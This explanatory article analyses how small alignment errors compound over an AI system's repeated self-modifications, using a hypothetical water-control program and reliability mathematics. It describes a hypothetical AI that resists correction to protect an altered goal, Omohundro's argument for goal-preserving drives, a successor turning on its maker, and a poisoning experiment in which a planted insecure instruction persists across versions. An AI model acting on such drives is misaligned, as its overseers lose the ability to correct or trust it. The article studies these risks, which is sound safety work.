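# Compounding of Small Alignment Errors Across Many Self-Modifications

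## Self-modification and how an error passes to later versions

An AI system that can rewrite its own program may do so many times, and each rewrite might change its goals. Even if the chance of this is tiny for each rewrite, enough rewrites could leave the system pursuing entirely different goals. AI safety researchers treat this as a problem of alignment, the agreement between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its makers intended. The problem motivated mathematical research on how a system could trust the successors it builds, and it has become a more practical concern since AI companies began using their models to write software for the next ones.

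### A system that rewrites itself three times

Suppose a program runs a town's water supply by controlling the pumps and valves, and can also rewrite itself. Its builders want water at every household tap, at low cost. Version 0 is the program as it was first installed.

In its first rewrite, the program swaps its demand forecast for a faster one. Version 1 still aims to supply water to every tap. In the second rewrite, the program replaces an expensive part of its scoring, the readings from household meters, with the pressure at the pumping stations. This pressure has tracked the household readings closely in every month on record. Version 2 then looks for a better control plan, scores the candidates by pumping-station pressure, and builds version 3 around the winner. The winning plan shuts the valves to two outlying districts with leaky pipes, which raises pressure at the pumps and lowers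 costs but leaves both districts without water.

A *self-modification* is a change that a system makes to its own code, design or weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training). Building a separate successor that replaces the old system also counts. Each self-modification is a *step*, and a *version* is the system before or after a step. The water program has taken three steps, so it has had four versions.

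An *alignment error* is a difference between the goals a version acts on and the goals its builders meant it to have. Version 2 already has one, but nobody in town could have noticed because it ran the pumps just as version 1 would have. Version 3 has the same error, which now causes harm. The third step succeeded by its own standard, since version 3 pursues exactly what version 2 pursued, but version 3 still has an alignment error because the definition compares its goals with what the builders intended, not with the previous version's goals.

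### How far AI systems build their successors

The argument for expecting many rounds of self-modification dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* but doubts that anything like this is close. Good's argument is about ability, and it doesn't guarantee that the last machine will share the first one's goals.

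The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines more strictly. The paper writes a learning system as *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*), where the system *A* produces a policy *h* from experience *E* and built-in preferences *B* about how to generalise. Ordinary machine learning changes *h* and usually leaves *B* as its designers set it. Under the paper's definition, self-improvement becomes recursive when the system improves *B* by itself and also revises the procedure that makes those improvements. The water program's second step was a change of this sort, because it altered the score that every later rewrite had to beat. Pu and colleagues warn that the old checks need to be reassessed after such a change, but nobody reassessed them in the water program example.

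No AI system yet designs and trains its successor alone. According to Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but people still chose the goals. In one trial, Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

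Outside assessments also suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, though the estimates are very uncertain. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the speed-up. The speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. Readers cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Salvaggio objects that such measures favour tasks with automatically checkable answers, and points to an experiment in which agents took on research questions from unpublished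 papers. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at recognising that an approach had failed and starting over.

For now, people and models build each new model together, and people can still discard a bad result. Anthropic's report also describes a future in which this is no longer true, where the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors" and people would understand it less and less as it spread. The company presents this as one of several possibilities and gives no rate for the compounding.

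### Why an error in goals differs from a bug

Suppose the water program's first rewrite had also introduced an ordinary bug that made the new forecast treat public holidays as working days, so taps ran dry every holiday. A later version that searches for ways to get water to households will find the shortfall and fix it because the fix serves its goal, and a more capable version will do this sooner.

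The switch to pump pressure doesn't get the same treatment. When somebody proposes going back to household meters, version 3 scores the proposal by its effect on pump pressure. Meters cost money, and reopening the valves would lower the pressure, so version 3 rejects the proposal. A more capable version will make things worse because it will be better at keeping the valves shut.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the general argument: almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goals from modification. Changing its own goal is one of the actions open to such a system, and it evaluates that action, like any other, with the goal it has now. Write *u* for its present utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and *v* for an altered one. With E for the expected value, and with equally capable later versions in both cases,

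E[*u* | later versions maximise *u*] ≥ E[*u* | later versions maximise *v*].

A system that maximises *u* therefore has no reason to switch to *v*, and usually a strong reason not to. Now let the switch happen anyway, by mistake. The successor maximises *v*, and the same inequality holds with the letters exchanged:

E[*v* | later versions maximise *v*] ≥ E[*v* | later versions maximise *u*].

The successor has no reason to switch back to the original goal, because the argument for keeping the current goal applies equally to the altered one.

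Before any error occurs, a system's tendency to preserve its goals should lower the risk of each self-modification. In a 2008 talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro reasoned that a subtle change of goals would ruin a system's entire future by the standards of its current goals, so a capable system would study itself in detail before changing its own code. How much the risk falls depends on whether the system can tell that its goals are about to change. Omohundro noted that builders may leave a system's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Such a system has trouble protecting its goals because it has no clear statement of them to compare a successor against.

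Omohundro listed three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, a utility function so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, and a conflict in which a system adds a taste for retaliation to deter an opponent. None of these would return a system to its original goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a case that might. A system facing shutdown may accept a change of goals if shutdown looks worse by its current goals. That gives people some leverage over a version with altered goals, but only while they can credibly threaten to turn it off.

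The argument is a prediction about systems that consider their goals when they plan. Omohundro describes these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

### Whether an altered successor would go back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that AI systems have reason not to modify themselves if they want to preserve their goals. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI. If the new system has a different goal, such as collecting steel, it competes with its maker for resources. Copying the goal does not necessarily prevent this conflict. If the original system values only the paperclips it makes itself, its successor will value only its own paperclips and will gain by removing its maker. Salib argues that a system that modifies its own code faces the same problem as one that builds a separate machine.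 A system that recognized this would wait until it could align its successors, so Salib predicted that progress would plateau for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

The acceleration at Anthropic does not look like a plateau, but it is a weak test because people there decide whether to build the next model.

Readers of a shorter forum version of the essay suggested that a system could make small changes, check after each one, keep backups, and restore the old version if something went wrong. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that a successor that had failed to inherit the original goals would not want to revert to them and would preserve its own. He allowed that a system might be able to predict a shift in its values just before it happened and stop there, but he doubted this would work unless the system could reliably monitor the relevant parts of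 itself.

This reply seems right about backups that the altered version controls. Version 3 of the water program could hold a perfect copy of version 1 and never load it. But a backup that the town's engineers control works as long as they notice the dry taps and can still overrule the program.

An error can also persist when no version protects it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent that performs tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted tasks that led the first agent to add a standing instruction to connect to websites without checking that they are genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean set of tasks. Nothing in the description suggests that the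 system defended the instruction. Plausibly, the clean tasks never penalised it, so the first agent had no reason to remove it.

### Three kinds of error

A rewrite can break the system. For example, a program that controls water pumps might crash on startup, stopping the pumps until engineers reinstall the previous version. A version that doesn't run can't build successors, so it can't pass the error on. Strictly, this isn't an alignment error, because a program that doesn't run doesn't act on any goals. It matters here mainly because ordinary software tests are good at catching it, and people can mistake a low crash rate for good evidence that rewrites preserve goals, when it is very weak evidence of that.

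A rewrite can also change the system's goal completely in a single step. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, ends up with the goal of burning books. Such a change usually alters behaviour a great deal, so a test before release has a fair chance of catching it. If the new version gets through, it has reason to defend the new goal from the start. The water program is a worse case, because its goal changed in one step but its behaviour did not change until the next.

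The values may also shift slightly. For example, each rewrite might make the program give cost one percent more weight relative to supply. The town would not recognise any single version as a failure. Each version protects its current values, including every shift it inherited, and does not resist changes too small for it to measure. Depending on the model of drift, these shifts may add up, cancel out or be counteracted by other forces. Somebody also has to decide how far the program may move before it counts as misaligned, a question that hardly arises with the book-burner.

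People learn and change all their lives and mostly stay recognisably themselves, but this is poor evidence about whether a self-improving AI would keep its values if it changes itself far more deeply than people do. Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Benja Fallenstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Muehlhauser pointed out that people's values do change fairly often, and argued that people barely modify themselves. When he went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, his brain kept the same basic learning algorithm, as far as anyone knows. Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to make much deeper changes than the ones that separate a human from a chimpanzee.

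Researchers studied tiling agents as a way to prevent these errors when a system designs its successor. A tiling agent's decision rule approves building successors with the same rule and the same goals, so the pattern repeats from version to version like tiles across a floor. The agent should accept a rewrite because it can establish that the new version will act well, and refuse one that would alter the goals. Fallenstein and others at MIRI studied a simplified agent that acts only on what it can prove, and found that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the most natural way for it to approve such successors. Fallenstein did not think a realistic AI would literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, but hoped that the simplified case would yield insights for later designs. Proof was attractive because a system that is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites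 must have only a very small chance of going wrong at each one.

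## How the risk of one step becomes the risk of many

### The same risk at every step

The more times a program will rewrite itself, the more reliable each rewrite has to be. Suppose the water program rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goals. The chance that the goals survive two rewrites is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. After a hundred rewrites it is about 90%, and after a thousand it is about 37%, so the program will probably have lost its goals by the end.

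The *per-step risk*, ε, is the probability that a step causes a failure of alignment, given that no earlier step has caused one. *Lifetime reliability* is the probability that no failure occurs in the whole sequence of N steps. To get through N steps, a system has to get through each one in turn, so the chances multiply. If ε is the same at every step,

lifetime reliability = (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Engineers know this as Lusser's law, and use it for machines that stop when any one of their parts breaks.

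A simpler form is accurate when ε is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − ε is then very close to −ε (the next term is −ε²/2), so the logarithm of the whole product is close to −εN, and

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ exp(−εN).

For the water program, εN is 1. The approximation gives a 36.79% chance of survival, and the exact formula gives 36.77%. Reliability therefore depends almost entirely on εN, so a system that takes a thousand times as many steps needs a per-step risk a thousand times smaller to be equally reliable. The chance of survival drops below one half when εN passes 0.693, which takes 693 steps at a per-step risk of 0.1%.

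Solving the formula for ε gives the per-step risk that a given target allows, which is about −ln(target)/N. For a target of 99%, this is about 0.01005/N.

| Steps | Largest ε for 99% lifetime reliability | Largest ε for 50% | Lifetime reliability if ε stays at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | about 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |
| One million | about 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0045% |
| One billion | about 10⁻¹¹ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | effectively zero |

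The 10⁻¹¹ in the bottom row is the one-in-100-billion risk that Fallenstein, in the MIRI interview, called sufficient but not really necessary. Lowering the target from 99% to 50% doesn't help much. It lets ε be 69 times larger, but going from a thousand steps to a million requires ε to be a thousand times smaller.

### Adding risks without assuming independence

Because ε is the risk of failure at a step given that nothing has failed so far, multiplying the chances of survival is correct even if failures depend on one another, provided that each step gets its own ε. The formula (1 − ε)ᴺ also assumes that ε is the same at every step. It does not require failures to be independent, though people often say it does.

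Two extreme cases show how much this matters. In one, a saboteur hides a fatal fault in one of the water program's thousand rewrites, chosen at random. Before the first rewrite, each has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one, but the program is certain to fail. ε starts at 1 in 1,000, rises to 1 in 500 if the first half of the rewrites go well, and reaches 1 at the last rewrite if the fault still hasn't turned up.

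In the other case, all thousand rewrites rely on the same assumption about the program's hardware. The assumption has a 0.1% chance of being false, and if it is false, every rewrite fails. Judged from the start, each rewrite again has a 0.1% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails is also 0.1%. Once the first rewrite succeeds, ε is zero for the rest.

So someone who knows only that each of a thousand steps has a 0.1% chance of failing can't say whether the total risk is 0.1%, 100% or something in between. Independent failures would make it 63%. What holds in every case is an upper limit, the *union bound*:

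P(at least one step fails) ≤ P(step 1 fails) + P(step 2 fails) + … + P(step N fails).

The sum counts an outcome once for every step that fails in it. If three steps fail together, the sum counts that outcome three times instead of once. The sum can therefore be too high but never too low. With the saboteur it is exact, because no two steps ever fail together.

When the total risk is small, the bound is only slightly higher than the risk would be if the steps failed independently. For a thousand steps at a risk of 10⁻⁵ each, the bound is 1%, and independence would make the total 0.995%. A designer can therefore set an acceptable total and divide it among the steps as a *risk budget*, without working out how the failures are related. The bound becomes useless once the sum of the step risks reaches 1, as it does for the water program, because every probability is at most 1.

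Software researchers also have to choose whether to treat failures as independent. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) analyses a video-encoding program running on hardware whose operations each fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁷. An earlier tool, Rely, treated the failures as independent. The newer analysis does not, so its estimate is more conservative but remains valid when failures are correlated. It proves that this program's failure probability is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ times the number of pixels processed. For 25 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, or 6,400 pixels, that is at most 0.9%. The limit grows in proportion to the amount of work, as a sum of equal risks does.

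### Risks that change from step to step

Real rewrites won't all be equally dangerous. A new demand forecast is probably safer than a new way of scoring plans. If the risks are ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on, lifetime reliability is

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)…

and as long as the individual risks are small, this is close to exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …)). The sum is what matters, and a few bad steps can make up nearly all of it. A system that takes 999 steps at a risk of one in a billion and one step at 10% has a lifetime reliability of about 90%. Making the 999 safe steps safer still would be wasted effort.

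The total risk can also stay low over any number of steps if the risk of each step falls fast enough. If the first step has a 1% risk and each later step has a tenth of the risk of the one before, the risks add up to about 1.11%, even if the system never stops rewriting itself.

Suppose the steps go on forever and the risk at each step t, εₜ, is below 1. Then the chance of never failing is above zero if and only if the sum of all the εₜ is finite.

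The proof uses the fact that 1 − x is at most exp(−x) for any x between 0 and 1, so the product is at most exp(−sum). If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onward the risks add up to less than one half, and by the union bound the system has a better than even chance of surviving all of those steps. Each of the finitely many steps before that has a risk below 1, so the chance of surviving them all is above zero. Multiplying the two chances gives a number above zero.

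The risk per step has to fall toward zero fast enough that its sum over all steps stays finite. Risks of 0.01/t and 0.01/t² at step t both start at 1% and approach zero. But the first adds up to 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, while the second adds up to 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.64%.

| Steps | Lifetime reliability if ε stays at 0.01 | if εₜ = 0.01/t | if εₜ = 0.01/t² |
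|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.004% | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| One million | effectively zero | 86.6% | 98.4% |
| One billion | effectively zero | 80.8% | 98.4% |
| Endless | zero | zero | 98.4% |

In the middle case, the chance of survival approaches zero, but very slowly. A system with a risk of 0.01/t at step t would need about 7 × 10²⁹ steps before its chance of survival fell below one half. A finite sum doesn't guarantee safety either, since risks that add up to 10 leave a chance of survival below one in 20,000. For any system that will take a limited number of steps, the sum of the risks over those steps is more useful to know than whether the sum would stay finite if the steps went on forever.

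*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the finite-sum condition to a *gate*, a test that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. Scrivens writes δₙ for the probability that the gate accepts the proposal at step n if that proposal is unsafe, and requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because a step goes wrong only if the proposal is unsafe and the gate accepts it. If unsafe proposals are rare, the actual risk of the step is much smaller than δₙ.

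At one point Scrivens overstates the result by calling a system that meets the condition "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. The condition only guarantees a chance above zero of never accepting an unsafe change, as Scrivens correctly writes elsewhere in the paper. In the 0.01/t² example that chance is 98.4%. A finite sum does guarantee with probability 1 that only finitely many steps fail. That would be reassuring if someone could undo each failure, but a single permanent failure would leave the system unsafe.

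The risk per step might fall because later versions are better at checking their successors, or because people solve some of the problems along the way. But a more capable version may attempt deeper changes that are harder to check. A system might also accept a constant risk ε of, say, one in ten billion per step because further checking takes computing time. It would then be certain to fail eventually if it kept modifying itself forever.

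### A fault that all the steps share

The examples so far have mostly treated the risk at each step as independent. But a system that checks every rewrite by the same method repeats any mistake in that method. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several steps or checks fail because of one shared fault.

Let q be the probability that the method is unsound, meaning that it can approve rewrites that change the goals. If it is sound, assume that it never does. Then

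lifetime reliability = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (chance of surviving all N steps with an unsound method).

The last term can't be negative, so lifetime reliability never falls below 1 − q, whether the system takes ten steps or ten trillion.

Suppose q is 1% and an unsound method fails at one step in ten. The risk at the first step is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, the same as the water program's. After a thousand steps, though, lifetime reliability is 99%, compared with 37% for the water program, because ε falls as the system survives. An unsound method would probably have failed early, so a system that has got through fifty steps is very likely to have a sound one. Its risk at the next step is down to about five in a million, even though the method itself hasn't improved. The per-step risks therefore have a finite sum, as the condition for endless steps requires.

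A clean record is reassuring only if people would have noticed a failure. In the water program, the change of goals at the second step had no visible effect until the third. A clean record is also weak evidence against rare faults. A thousand good steps practically rule out a fault that affects one step in ten, but a fault that affects one step in a million has a 99.9% chance of not occurring in those thousand steps.

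The shared fault also limits how much extra care can help. If an unsound method has some fixed chance of failing at each step, it will eventually fail, so lifetime reliability settles at 1 − q, which only a lower q can raise.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar point about scientific risk assessments, using the example of possible dangers from particle physics experiments. The probability an assessment gives for a hazard holds only if its main argument is correct, and for very small risks the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the probability it produces. If a designer claims a per-step risk of 10⁻¹¹ over a billion steps and the claim is right, lifetime reliability is 99%. But if the argument behind the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and failure is practically certain when it is wrong, lifetime reliability drops to about 94%. Improving the claimed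 figure to 10⁻¹⁵ would raise it only to 95%.

Estimating q is hard. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, discusses a theory of software certification that uses confidence that a program has no faults to derive a conservative prediction of how long it will run without failing. The usual way to evaluate a certification standard would be to count the faults or failures it prevents, but Rushby points out that safety-critical software has to be so good that nobody expects any. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine evidence that a program is free of faults with evidence about how often it fails, and remark that engineers rarely do this explicitly. An AI developer would have a harder job, because "free of faults" would have to include having the right goals.

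The tiling-agent researchers wanted to limit the fresh risk that each step adds to the risk all steps share. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, disclaims any hope of absolute safety. Its stated aim is for the total risk to have no significant "conditionally independent component" for each self-modification, so that if the shared foundations are sound, another step should add almost no risk. Proof looked suitable because a theorem is as reliable as the axioms behind it, however many other theorems are proved from them.

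With both sorts of risk present, and assuming that an unsound method eventually fails, lifetime reliability is (1 − q)(1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is now the fresh risk that remains at each step when the method is sound. If q is 1% and ε is 10⁻¹¹, reliability is 98% after a billion steps but only 0.0045% after a trillion. Because q applies once and ε applies at every step, even a tiny fresh risk outweighs a much larger shared one over a long enough sequence.

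### What the pessimistic result assumes

The conclusion that a self-modifying system will almost certainly lose its goals rests on four assumptions: the system takes very many steps, each step adds fresh risk, failures can't be undone, and a step either preserves the goals or loses them.

The number of steps, N, depends partly on how a step is defined. If the water program bundles a thousand small edits into one release, N becomes a thousand times smaller, but each release is about a thousand times as risky as an edit, so lifetime reliability stays the same. A per-step risk therefore means little unless we know what counts as a step. Making fewer edits in total would reduce the risk, and it isn't obvious that an AI needs billions of rewrites to become very capable, since people reached their present abilities without rewriting their brains. A careful system that couldn't make its rewrites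 safe enough might choose to make fewer of them.

Rewrites that come from the same program and pass through the same checks will share many of their faults, so treating their risks as fully independent probably overstates the danger. But each rewrite also introduces something new that could be wrong in its own way, and the trillion-step example shows that even a small new risk at each step can add up.

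Lifetime reliability is the chance that no version ever fails, but people may care more about whether the current version has the right goals. The two are the same only if failures are irreversible. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect that an altered system won't restore its old goals by itself, but people or other systems with the power to repair it might restore them.

Dropping the all-or-nothing assumption, by contrast, can make the outlook worse. If each rewrite gives cost one percent more weight, as in the earlier example of a slow shift, no single step counts as a failure, so ε is zero and the formula gives a lifetime reliability of 100%. But after seventy rewrites, the weight on cost has doubled. The formula does not capture this because it has no term for the size or direction of a change.

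## The per-step reliability numbers that have been claimed

Two numbers recur in discussions of this problem: a billion self-modifications and a risk of one in 100 billion at each. Fallenstein calculated the second from the first, and neither came from measuring an AI system.

### How "a large number" became a billion

The hope of keeping an AI's goals intact through many rewrites is older than either figure. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the argument that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI could always rewrite its code to escape its constraints. He replied that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. For example, he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder.

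An AI could still change a goal by mistake. To avoid this, Yudkowsky looked to how engineers check a chip with 155 million transistors, which they can't patch after it ships. An engineer chooses the intermediate results, a complex program fills in the formal proof between them, and a simple program checks every line. He thought an AI that could invent designs and verify its steps "with extreme reliability" might keep its goals stable through "a large number of self-modifications".

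Yudkowsky put no figure on either phrase. The chapter does mention a proof of ten billion steps, which he considered just as reliable as a proof of ten steps. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a similar point he had made on a mailing list in 2005. A proof with billions of lines does not imply an AI with billions of versions, because a single rewrite might need an enormous proof, and an AI might need very few rewrites.

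The figure of a billion self-modifications appeared a few years later, in online discussions of MIRI's work. Yudkowsky argued that over that many modifications, any independent risk at each one adds up to near-certain failure, so a designer has to eliminate that kind of risk altogether.

Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if taken literally, because a system can get through a billion steps if the new risk at each one is small enough. But he was arguing against people who would settle for a rough safety method with, say, a 40% chance of working, and his point holds up well against them. Even a 40% chance of getting through a billion steps requires a per-step risk below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. A designer who has never thought about per-step risk is unlikely to reach that by luck, so the real chance of success is probably much closer to zero than to 40%.

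The billion was a round number that stood for "very many". Nobody in these exchanges derived it from a plan for an AI or from a theory of how minds improve.

### Where one in 100 billion comes from

Fallenstein's per-step figure, from the 2013 interview with MIRI, is a 1% total risk divided among a billion steps. It is a design target and isn't evidence of whether any real system would meet it.

Fallenstein added that such a low risk was "not really necessary" because the steps don't all have to be equally safe. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested a statistical method that allows somewhat larger risks in some cases. With a simple risk budget of 1%, for example, a system could take a 0.5% risk on one rewrite, as long as the risk of the others averaged 5 × 10⁻¹². Fallenstein still thought most rewrites would need extremely high confidence.

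Yudkowsky gave a more extreme figure in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a discussion between MIRI staff and three sceptics (Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei). He imagined a team that had calculated a 90% chance that its superintelligence would work, and asked why it hadn't made slightly more effort and reached 99.99999%. That figure is for the whole system, so over a billion steps it would require a per-step risk of 10⁻¹⁶, which is 100,000 times lower than Fallenstein's.

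Yudkowsky wasn't proposing 99.99999% as a calculated standard. He thought that a team able to establish 90% for something so complex could push the number much higher, and he did not believe that statistical testing could establish even 90%. In another exchange, he challenged Steinhardt to reach a per-step risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by testing. At that risk, a system could take 10⁹⁸ steps before its total risk reached 1%, so the number is best read as rhetoric.

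All of these figures are targets or illustrations. None is an estimate of how often a rewrite would actually change an AI's goals.

### Whether a careful mind would make a billion changes

Fallenstein used a thought experiment, addressed to Steinhardt, to try to show why the risks would have to be tiny. Suppose somebody emulates Steinhardt's brain in software. The emulation wants to save the world, and sets out to become superintelligent without losing its values. It tries to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

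Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it thought hard about how much confidence each change needed, realised that ordinary reasoning couldn't supply it, and decided not to make a billion changes. The only way Fallenstein knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes was to write formal proofs and have a computer check them. A convincing argument that ordinary reasoning was enough would have changed Fallenstein's mind.

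The thought experiment assumes a billion changes, but an emulation that stops when it is no longer confident in effect chooses its own number. If its best reasoning reduces the risk of each change to one in a million, it can make about 10,000 changes and still have a 99% chance of keeping its values. It then matters a great deal whether 10,000 well-chosen changes are enough to produce a superintelligence, and nobody in the discussion knew.

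Steinhardt didn't think the emulation captured the disagreement. He found the case for MIRI's research very abstract and asked for concrete examples. The ones he could think of, from his own work in AI and program verification, counted against it. He argued that an AI can choose to consider only rewrites that are easy to reason about, and that existing techniques had already done well on fairly complex programs. Fallenstein answered that nobody could write down a self-rewriting general AI that ran into the problem, because nobody could write down any general AI. That was a fair reply in 2013, but it also meant that the figure of billions of rewrites was a guess about a system nobody could describe.

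Another critic pointed out that people modify themselves in small ways all the time, and that determined people can mostly keep their goals. The reply was that people don't make billions of sequential self-modifications, so their example can't show that human-quality reasoning would be enough for an AI that does. This is correct, but the critic then asked why an AI would need billions when people don't.

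The answers to that were weak. One participant said that an AI could change its code far more easily than a person can change a brain, which explains why it might make billions of changes but not why it would have to. Another said that evolution did make billions of sequential modifications to produce human intelligence. But evolution keeps whichever random mutations happen to help, and an AI that understood its own design could presumably get much further with each change.

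### What counts as a step

A billion steps may be many or few, depending on what counts as a step. Steinhardt objected that MIRI treated self-modification as something separate, when nearly all learning is self-modification and existing algorithms do it constantly. If he is right, each update to a neural network's weights is a step. A software engineer might count edits to the code. The philosopher Toby Ord and Anthropic both describe recursive self-improvement as AI systems building their successors, which would make each new system a step.

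The table shows how much the choice matters for a system that runs for ten years. The rates are invented.

| What counts as a step | Assumed rate | Steps in ten years | Largest ε for 99% lifetime reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | one per second | about 316 million | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Code edit | 1,000 per day | about 3.7 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| New model generation | one per month | 120 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

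The bottom row isn't an easier standard than the top one. If a single system did all three, each model generation would contain about 2.6 million weight updates.

In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky did not want to count ordinary learning as self-modification. He called every self-modification a potentially critical failure because it changes the code, whereas learning adds something new within a clearly defined set of algorithms.

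Commenters on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* tried to make this distinction exact. One used Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers with a fixed table of rules and a tape for memory. On this account, a calculator or a game of Tetris doesn't modify itself, because it changes its memory but never its rules. Another commenter objected that a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, also has fixed rules. Yet it can emulate a machine that rewrites its own rules, and that emulated machine seems to modify itself.

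Neural networks raise the same difficulty. The program that runs the network can stay the same throughout training, so by the calculator standard nothing has modified itself. But the weights determine most of what the network does, including whatever goals it acts on, which is a good reason to count a change of weights as a self-modification, even though this makes N very large.

### Which steps could change the goals

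It may make more sense to count only the steps that could affect the system's goals. Yudkowsky told the sceptics that the danger lies in the part of a system that modifies the system, and in whatever directly controls its policies. An error there can distort the purpose of every later version. He was much less worried about a part that only suggests proofs. If a reliable checker examines a suggestion, its source doesn't matter unless that source is a hostile superintelligence that can escape its confinement.

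Amodei asked about a visual system that Google might build with statistical learning. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system into a friendly AI if a well-understood algorithm adjusted a separate set of parameters and made no policy decisions. He would be considerably more nervous about a learned controller that steered the AI's own thinking. The *Tiling Agents* post gives a similar example of dangerous code, namely code that can affect how a system represents or interprets its goals.

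If only one rewrite in a thousand touches such code, and the rest carry no risk to the goals, a billion rewrites include a million dangerous ones. The per-step risk that allows 99% lifetime reliability then rises from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸.

It may be hard to tell which rewrites are dangerous. Amodei thought an AI with a perceptual module would probably understand the module's limitations. But the water program's switch to pump pressure, which looked like only a change of sensor, also changed its goal, because the program used that sensor to score its plans.

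A system may also have no separate part that holds its goals. Steinhardt observed that the brain has no small computational core, and that hardly any of its decisions come from a single place. A trained neural network is probably closer to the brain in this respect than to a program with a goal stored in one file. If so, nearly every weight update could shift its goals a little.

Steinhardt was optimistic because one bad change is less likely to ruin everything if decisions depend on many parts. Spreading the goals across a system may therefore increase the number of steps that matter while reducing the risk of each. Yudkowsky replied that brains tolerate the kinds of disturbance they have already met, plus a bit more by accident, and that people can't edit their own code. Neither had a way to work out whether the extra steps or the lower risk per step would have the larger effect.

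### What testing could show about ε

The most direct way to estimate ε would be to try a step many times and count the failures. If testers run n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about exp(−εn). This chance falls to 5% when εn reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So n trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

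By this rule, showing that ε is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure. Showing that it is below Fallenstein's 10⁻¹¹ would take 300 billion. If one trial failed, the 10⁻⁸ bound would require about 474 million trials in total.

In both cases the testers need about 300 times as many trials as the system will take steps, since the risk allowed per step is 10⁻⁸ for a million steps and 10⁻¹¹ for a billion. That is equivalent to testing 300 complete lifetimes of the system without a failure. Defining steps as larger units doesn't reduce the number of lifetimes. The 120 monthly model generations in the table would need about 36,000 trials without a failure, which is again 300 lifetimes.

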